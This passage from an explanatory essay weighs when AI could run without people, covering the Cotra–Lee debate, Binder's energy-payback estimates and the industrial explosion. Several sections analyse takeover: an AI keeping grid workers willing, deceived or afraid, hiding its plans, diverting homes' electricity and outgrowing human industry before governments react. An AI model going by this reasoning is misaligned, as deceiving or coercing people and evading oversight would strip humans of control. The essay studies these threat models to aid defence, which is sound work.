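The number of robots needed to run a grid also looks manageable. The American electricity industry employs about 378,000 people, according to *Society's Resilience to a Total Loss of Agriculture*. A robot working around the clock could work as many hours as about four employees, so around 90,000 robots could replace the whole workforce if they were as skilled and never broke down. This estimate excludes the people who make the equipment, who are harder to count and work all over the world.

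### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks self-sufficient AI is much further off than Cotra does. In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Lee gives a median of 50 years, a less than 10% chance that it happens within 20 years, and a 10–20% chance that it never happens. He and Cotra disagree on four main points.

**Robot hands.** Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots a year, but the robots are not very useful. Cotra thinks this is mainly because their software is not good enough. Lee thinks the bodies are inadequate too, especially the hands, which cannot match the human hand's many touch sensors and precise control of force. Cotra would like to know whether anyone could build an excellent hand for $100 million, which would show whether the obstacle is cost or knowledge.

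A human body can work for decades and heals small injuries by itself. Lee says a robot is not worth using if a motor in its elbow wears out every week. He compares humanoids with Starship's delivery robots, which are little more than boxes on wheels. The delivery robots worked well when he saw them six years earlier but are still not everywhere. Cotra expects robots to improve much faster once AI is doing much of the work.

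**Tacit knowledge.** Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished but their machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers know unwritten details about particular machines. Cotra replies that companies will train AI to do those jobs because more chips are so valuable, and that a sufficiently capable AI could learn the rest by trial and error.

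Cotra thinks a reasonably sized AI civilisation would need millions of bodies, but that perhaps only thousands would have to be human. Lee thinks it would need far more people, perhaps tens of millions. Even if machines do 99% of a job at a mine in Chile, somebody still has to be there to do the rest.

Cotra has the better argument about knowledge, because once one AI has learned to run a machine, it can pass the skill to every copy with almost no extra work, whereas a human engineer has to train each successor. Lee has the better argument about repair, because better software reduces wear but worn-out motors still have to be replaced. The number of robots is less of an obstacle than it looks. If factories made 10,000 robots this year and doubled their output every year, they would have made about 2.5 million in total after seven more years and 20 million after ten. But if most robots lasted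 only a few months, far fewer would be in use.

Self-sufficiency in ten years therefore requires robots to become reliable soon, and mines, chip factories and power plants to adopt them almost immediately. This could happen, but somewhat later seems more likely. Lee's median of 50 years looks too long if AI does much of the engineering. Lee and Cotra would both change their minds if the number and quality of robots grew faster or more slowly than they expect. Cotra also mentions that AI could skip humanoid robots by inventing tiny machines closer to living cells. Lee accepts that this is possible but thinks it could take decades.

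### Control with people still at work

If an AI killed everyone in the next year or two, most of the grid would fail within days, and very few data centres have enough solar panels, batteries and robots to carry on without it. Heninger is therefore right about an AI that has made no preparations, but he goes too far if he means that no AI could survive, because one well-prepared site might last for years and possibly rebuild.

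Killing people more slowly would not avoid the problem. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes his team's research and points out that a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. An AI trying to kill everyone would have to find the survivors after society had collapsed. Vermeer therefore says it would need to be able to keep going without human support. He says it would also need the goal of causing extinction, control of the systems that do the killing, and the ability to get people's help while hiding its plans.

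None of this protects people from an AI that takes control and leaves them at their jobs. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that people will willingly hand over power grids and other important systems, because companies that let AI act freely will outcompete those that check its decisions. In 2016, for example, Google used an AI from DeepMind to cut the energy needed to cool its servers by 40%. Such gains are hard to give up once people depend on them. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off the country's electricity for two minutes as a tribute, but settled for a voluntary dimming of lights after critics objected to the cost and danger.

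An AI in control of a working economy could use the roughly 50 GW of AI data centres that already exist, and utility workers would keep them supplied, so it would not need a new power source. Capping the power supply would limit how many copies it could run and how quickly it could build more, but would not remove it from control. The workers could still cut off its power if enough of them agreed, so the AI would have to keep them willing, deceived or afraid.

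Getting enough human help would become easier as the AI needed fewer people. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI takes tens of millions of people. Once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, she says, a small group of willing or coerced helpers could be enough. Heninger's doubt that an AI could win over all the people it needed would then matter much less. In *AI 2027*, the AI runs the economy with human help for about two years and kills people only after it has built a robot workforce, so the scenario avoids the problem of a failing grid.

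## A robot economy that builds its own power supply

An AI with a robot workforce would no longer depend on human workers, but it would still need electricity. Robots that build more robots and factories must also build the power plants to run them, and their economy can't keep growing faster than its energy supply. *AI 2027* gives no power budget for this stage, though researchers have since tried to work one out.

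### Three stages of growth

Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar described the process in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which they call a rough research note, for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. In an industrial explosion, robot factories build more and better robot factories, which rapidly speeds up physical production. Davidson and Hadshar expect it to start after AI has automated most mental work, and to have three stages.

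At first, people would still do the physical work, but AI would direct them. Workers might wear cameras and microphones so that an AI could watch and correct their work. Davidson and Hadshar think this could raise physical output about tenfold: twofold from more productive workers, threefold from better-run firms, and twofold from office workers moving into manual jobs.

Robots would then replace the human workers. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that, with today's physical technology, the number of robots and other machines could double about once a year. Their first method starts from the yearly output of American factories, which is worth about half as much as the factories' buildings and equipment. At that rate, factories that made only more factories would take two years to double, though better management by AI might cut that to a year or less. Their second method calculates how soon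 a $100,000 robot could pay for itself by doing $240,000 of work a year, which is five months. Including the cost of rapid factory construction raises this to one or two years, and including cheap AI labour lowers it to about one.

The last stage is nanotechnology, in which microscopic machines build almost anything. Davidson and Hadshar think such machines might double their numbers in days or weeks, because fruit flies can do so in days and rats in about six weeks.

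Energy appears in these estimates mainly as a final limit. Davidson and Hadshar calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could run 100 trillion robots if each used as little power as a human body. They do not examine whether the power supply could grow tenfold in the first stage. Good management would not remove the need for much more power, because the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the minimum energy that chemistry allows. Making ten times as much of these metals would take at least five times as much energy as the best plants use now.

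### What today's industries could do

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), examined the one-year estimate in a four-part series on LessWrong in 2026. He summarised the results in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026). He used the US government's input-output tables, which record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. The entry for aluminium smelting, for example, shows how much electricity, ore and machining smelters bought. Other tables list each industry's buildings and machines.

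Binder models an economy in which robots and chips replace all workers and all output goes into new capacity, then looks for the mix of industries that can expand together fastest. With American production methods from 2017, this economy doubles about once a year. The present economy grows far more slowly, mostly because extra factories are useless without people to staff them. The cost of the robots hardly affects the result, because a $30,000 robot that replaces a $30-an-hour worker around the clock pays for itself in six weeks.

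The real economy would need several years to reach that pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and too few machines. Binder models the change in *The AI industrial explosion part 2*, keeping living standards at today's level. In his model, output of machinery and metals doubles within months. Utilities, which include electricity, grow the slowest of the industries that matter for growth. They are already a large part of the economy, so there is little spare capacity to redirect, and power plants take a lot of equipment to build.

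If factories ran around the clock and new ones opened instantly, utilities would double their output in 2.4 years. With a half-year construction delay and half of output reinvested, the first doubling would take 4.3 years and the second 2.3. With a one-year delay and 30% reinvested, the first doubling would take 6.7 years. Converting existing buildings and machines would save a few months at most, because people are still using most of them and most of the rest are things like houses.

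The robots themselves would need little of this electricity. At Binder's figure of about 1 kW each, 100 million robots would draw 100 GW, twice the capacity of today's AI data centres. Making the metals, plastics and machines for a growing economy would take far more.

In *The AI industrial explosion part 3*, Binder redesigns production for cheap robot labour, using only methods that companies have used at some point since 1947. Factories would no longer need offices or canteens, and it would make sense to build cheap machines that wear out sooner. The economy could then double in four to eight months.

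### Energy payback time

The last part of the series asks how far energy limits this growth. Energy payback time is how long a power source must run to produce the energy it took to build:

T = energy needed to build the source ÷ power it delivers.

A source that delivers a steady 1 GW and takes 8.76 TWh to build has a payback time of one year. Now suppose an economy uses all its power, P, to build more power sources. Over a short time t it produces P × t of energy, which is enough to build P × t ÷ T of new supply. The supply therefore grows by a fraction 1/T per unit of time, and since a real economy also needs energy for other things:

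growth rate ≤ 1/T.

Growth compounds, so the doubling time is at least 0.69 × T, where T is the time a power source takes to generate as much energy as was used to build it and 0.69 is the natural logarithm of 2. T is about a year for today's large solar farms, so an economy that ran on them would take at least about eight months to double, even if it built nothing but solar farms.

Every industry has a payback time of this kind, since steel mills need steel and machine-tool factories need machine tools. In the input-output tables, the energy industries have the longest payback times. Oil and gas extraction takes 0.11 years to produce what its expansion requires, compared with 0.05 years for iron and steel. If solar farms supplied all the energy, the payback time for electricity would be 1.57 years. The table gives the maximum growth rate of the whole economy under three assumptions about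 energy.

| Energy supply | Maximum growth rate per year | Doubling time | Growth over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's mix, mostly fossil fuels | 1.15 | 7 months | 310-fold |
| Today's solar panels | 0.48 | 17 months | 11-fold |
| Free and unlimited | About 1.5 | 5.5 months | 1,800-fold |

These rates compound continuously, so 1.15 a year means growing 3.2-fold in a year. They apply only once the economy has shifted to the fastest-growing mix of industries.

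Leaving energy out of a forecast of a robot economy's growth causes a small error if the economy burns fossil fuels and a large one if it runs on today's solar panels. With fossil fuels, the omission shortens the forecast doubling time by less than two months. With solar panels, it makes growth look three times as fast as it could be.

Binder expects cheap oil to run out once the economy has grown severalfold. Coal and gas would last much longer, but burning them on that scale would do vast damage to the climate. His summary gives a doubling time "closer to two years than one" for an economy that switches to solar, batteries and nuclear power. That is longer than 17 months, probably because the summary includes offices and other overheads that he later removed.

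### A solar grid designed to copy itself

A normal solar panel is heavy and durable because it has to last 25 years or more. In an economy that doubles every few months, a panel that old would be a tiny part of the total, so its durability would be mostly wasted. Binder therefore designed a power system to last one year and take as little energy as possible to build.

The panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, which robots roll out over the ground and fasten with steel staples. Two thin layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light very well, turn 25% of the sunlight into electricity. A square metre weighs about 100 grams, roughly a hundredth of a normal panel's weight. In a sunny place it would deliver an average of 40 watts. Making the panel alone takes 4.1 megajoules per square metre, which it would generate in a little over a day.

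The rest of the system takes longer to make up for the energy used to build it. Iron-air batteries supply power at night. They store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. By Binder's figures they hold about 12 hours' worth of power, enough for a night but not for a cloudy week. Aluminium lines carry the power 1,000 kilometres. Building the whole system takes 0.90 megajoules for each watt it delivers. A watt is one joule per second, so the system takes 900,000 seconds, or 10.4 days, to deliver as much energy as was used to build it. The long lines account for more than half of that time.

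Factories take energy to build too. A company can normally spread that energy over decades of production. But in an economy growing at a rate g, the average machine is only 1/g old, so the energy is spread over fewer products. Binder calculates a break-even time for each process, which is how long the equipment must run before the energy put into its products equals the energy used to build it. An aluminium smelting cell takes 2.6 terajoules to build, and 62 terajoules go into the metal it makes each year, so it breaks even in about 16 days.

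He multiplies each process's share of the 10.4 days by its break-even time and adds up the results, which gives 154 days squared. The full payback time, in days, is then:

T = 10.4 + 154g.

At the fastest possible growth, g equals 1/T. Substituting this gives a quadratic equation:

154g² + 10.4g = 1

g = (−10.4 + √(10.4² + 4 × 154)) ÷ (2 × 154) ≈ 0.054 per day.

The supply would grow by 5.4% a day and double in 13 days. Building factories and processing materials also takes time, during which the energy already used produces nothing. Allowing for this delay raises the doubling time to 16 days.

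| Design | Payback, excluding factories | Doubling time, including factories | Doubling time with delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used on site, no storage | 1.7 days | 6.7 days | 9.2 days |
| Used on site, with storage | 4.3 days | 7.3 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 km away, no storage | 12.3 days | 19 days | 23 days |
| 1,000 km away, with storage | 10.4 days | 13 days | 16 days |

Batteries are worth building when solar power has to travel a long distance, because a line without them has to carry the full midday output and needs about 2.5 times as much conductor.

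Better chemistry could shorten these times, but even if making every material took only the minimum energy that thermodynamics allows, the payback time for the long-distance design with storage would be 3.4 days, not counting the factories. Nanotechnology would face the same limit if it had to store power and send it across a country. If tiny machines used the power where they collected it, Binder can't rule out doubling in several days, which is within the range that Davidson and Hadshar took from insects.

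### Which assumptions matter most

Nobody has built such a system, and some of its parts do not yet exist outside laboratories. Perovskite cells of this kind have reached 28% efficiency in the lab, but no company makes them at scale. The plastic film would have to keep them dry for a year outdoors. One of the battery's catalysts has lasted only hundreds of hours in tests. Even so, the design has room for error. If the panels took ten times as much energy to make as Binder assumes, the energy payback time, excluding factories, would rise from 10 days to about 26, still far less than a year.

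The estimates for the factories are harder to trust. Binder used Anthropic's Claude models to help design the system and to work out the lightest possible plant for each of 36 processes. Today's equivalents of most of these plants weigh between one and six times as much. When he repeated the calculation with as much equipment as present-day industry uses, the doubling time rose to 32 days, not counting delays. About a month is a safer figure than 13 days, though both are much shorter than any doubling time from the input-output tables.

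The 16-day figure assumes that all the factories are next to one another. If materials instead spent up to 12 days in transit at every step, the power supply would still double in about ten days to a month, depending on the design.

Robot labour is a much larger assumption. According to Davidson and Hadshar, companies had made fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots in total by 2025. Dean budgeted 62 GW for all AI data centres in 2027, and a solar grid that supplied that much would cover about 2,300 square kilometres. To double the grid in 16 days, robots would have to lay almost 150 square kilometres of solar film a day and also run the mines and factories that supplied the film.

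Materials would not run short at first. The table compares the amounts the grid would need with known reserves, which are deposits that companies can profitably mine now.

| Material | Needed for 18,000 GW | Needed for 100,000 GW | Known reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copper | 16 million tonnes | 88 million tonnes | 980 million tonnes |
| Iodine | 1.6 million tonnes | 9.1 million tonnes | 6.3 million tonnes |
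| Caesium | 0.06 million tonnes | 0.31 million tonnes | At most 0.19 million tonnes |

The smaller grid would supply almost five times as much electricity as the world now uses, but its panels would last only a year. Just replacing them would use up the known caesium reserves in about three years unless the robots recycled the caesium. Binder thinks designs without caesium should be possible, and seawater contains plenty of iodine.

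The calculation also leaves out permits, landowners and voters. In part 3 of the series, Binder removes all regulatory time and counts only how long equipment takes to make, not how long buyers wait for it. He assumes a robot economy would have no backlog for transformers and turbines. This is reasonable once robots have built enough transformer factories, but it is little help in estimating the first few years, when the backlog would still exist.

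Even if the energy supply could double every two or three weeks, the rest of the economy might grow more slowly. Chips, vehicles and robots have longer supply chains than plastic film and aluminium wire. Binder accepts that these supply chains could limit growth more than energy does, and says their effect is harder to calculate from basic physics.

### Real solar growth and the critics

Solar power already grows quickly by industrial standards. Forethought notes that solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years when demand was high. On the Texas grid, maximum solar output doubled about every 20 months between 2020 and 2025, and batteries grew even faster, though from almost nothing. China's solar capacity grew by more than a third in 2025, fast enough to double in a little over two years. But at the pace of the first ten months of 2026, doubling would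 take more than five years.

A robot economy running on today's solar panels could double every 17 months, only slightly faster than Texas solar did. This makes the input-output result more believable, but the comparison is imperfect because Texas bought its panels from factories elsewhere and did not have to double its steel mills and mines at the same time. The redesigned grid would double almost 40 times as fast as Texas solar, a rate with no industrial precedent.

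In the LessWrong comments on Davidson and Hadshar's *The industrial explosion*, one reader objected that solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, which puts a hard limit on how fast a solar-powered factory can copy itself. Another replied that physics allows faster growth than current panels do, since duckweed, a small water plant, can double in a day or two. The objector mostly agreed, but expected panels to stop getting lighter once a windstorm could destroy them. Wind is a good test for Binder's film, which is held down only by staples.

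Another reader pointed out that a new mine takes more than a decade of exploration, almost two years of planning and permits, and 2.6 years to build and start up. Davidson replied that a long lead time does not prevent fast growth. If robots double every year and mines take three years to build, robot owners can start eight times as many mines in each three-year cycle as in the last. That works only if investors order the mines years before they need them, and the reader doubted that anyone could finance this at the very high interest rates such a boom would bring. Davidson also acknowledged that his estimate assumes people reinvest all output. If they kept consuming 80% of it, robots would take five times as long to double.

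Some sources also question whether any of this will happen. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), a review of the arguments, finds explosive growth plausible if AI can replace most human labour, but says that high confidence is unwarranted. It lists regulation and physical bottlenecks among the open questions. Vasco Grilo reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, and wrote that Binder's work shows an industrial explosion is possible but provides very little information about how likely it is.

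Grilo's criticism is fair, because a maximum growth rate doesn't show whether people will allow that growth. Binder does give reasons to expect that somebody would. He argues that an automated economy could go almost anywhere, so if a state or country banned it, the neighbours would grow rich instead. He also thinks growth would continue even if a few jobs still needed humans. If people still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers.

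His argument about location fits what has happened to American data centres so far, since most refusals have moved projects instead of ending them. But solar power needs much more land than a data centre, and voters have already rejected many data centres. Countries with empty deserts and governments that can ignore local opposition would have an advantage. Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* raises the possibility that authoritarian states lose the race to build advanced AI but still win the race to build the industry.

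### What this means for a takeover

Davidson and Hadshar think a faster industrial explosion would let AI overthrow humanity sooner, because many routes to takeover depend on controlling new physical infrastructure. Energy limits would slow the start of that explosion. If full automation arrived in mid-2028, when the special economic zones in *AI 2027* open, electricity supply would first double in about 2032 in Binder's more realistic cases. In *AI 2027*, however, robot factories and solar panels already cover prairies and icecaps by 2030. To keep to that schedule, the AI would need much better solar technology almost immediately, or would have to take electricity from people.

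Binder's four-year estimate assumes that human living standards are protected, but an AI that had already taken control would not have to protect them. It might well cut off homes, shops and offices and use their electricity for factories, much as Branwen expects it to do for data centres. It could also burn coal and gas without worrying about the climate. The slow start is therefore a stronger obstacle to an AI that still needs human cooperation than to one that no longer does.

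Energy would hardly limit the later stages if the redesigned grid worked. Building the first gigawatt would take about as much energy as the Abilene campus uses in nine days at full power, not counting the factories. Growing from 1 GW to 3,700 GW, the world's present average electricity use, would take 12 doublings. At 16 days each, that is a little over six months, compared with 17 years using today's solar panels. A self-sufficient AI, in Cotra's sense, could survive with either technology, but only the redesigned grid would let it outgrow human industry within a year.

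A robot economy could not build its own power supply in secret. A million copies of a model can share one data centre, but each gigawatt from the redesigned grid would need about 38 square kilometres of solar film. At 62 GW the panels would cover nearly the area of Luxembourg, and at 3,700 GW slightly more than the area of Greece. Satellite images would show the panels, mines, smelters and power lines long before then.

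People could not tell from the panels alone that they were in danger, because a profitable company's solar farm would look the same. They would also have little time to decide. At 16 days per doubling, the grid would grow from 62 GW to 3,700 GW in about three months, and half of its final area would appear in the last 16 days. If growth took years, as it would with today's technology, governments would have far longer to find out who controlled the robots.

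The film would also be easy to attack. It is slightly thinner than a sheet of office paper, and the lines that carry its power are 1,000 kilometres long. Every panel wears out after a year, so if people destroyed the factories that make replacements, the power supply would disappear within about 12 months. They would have to act early, because the same factories could make weapons. Binder points out that a two-year head start in an economy that doubles every year means four times the production.
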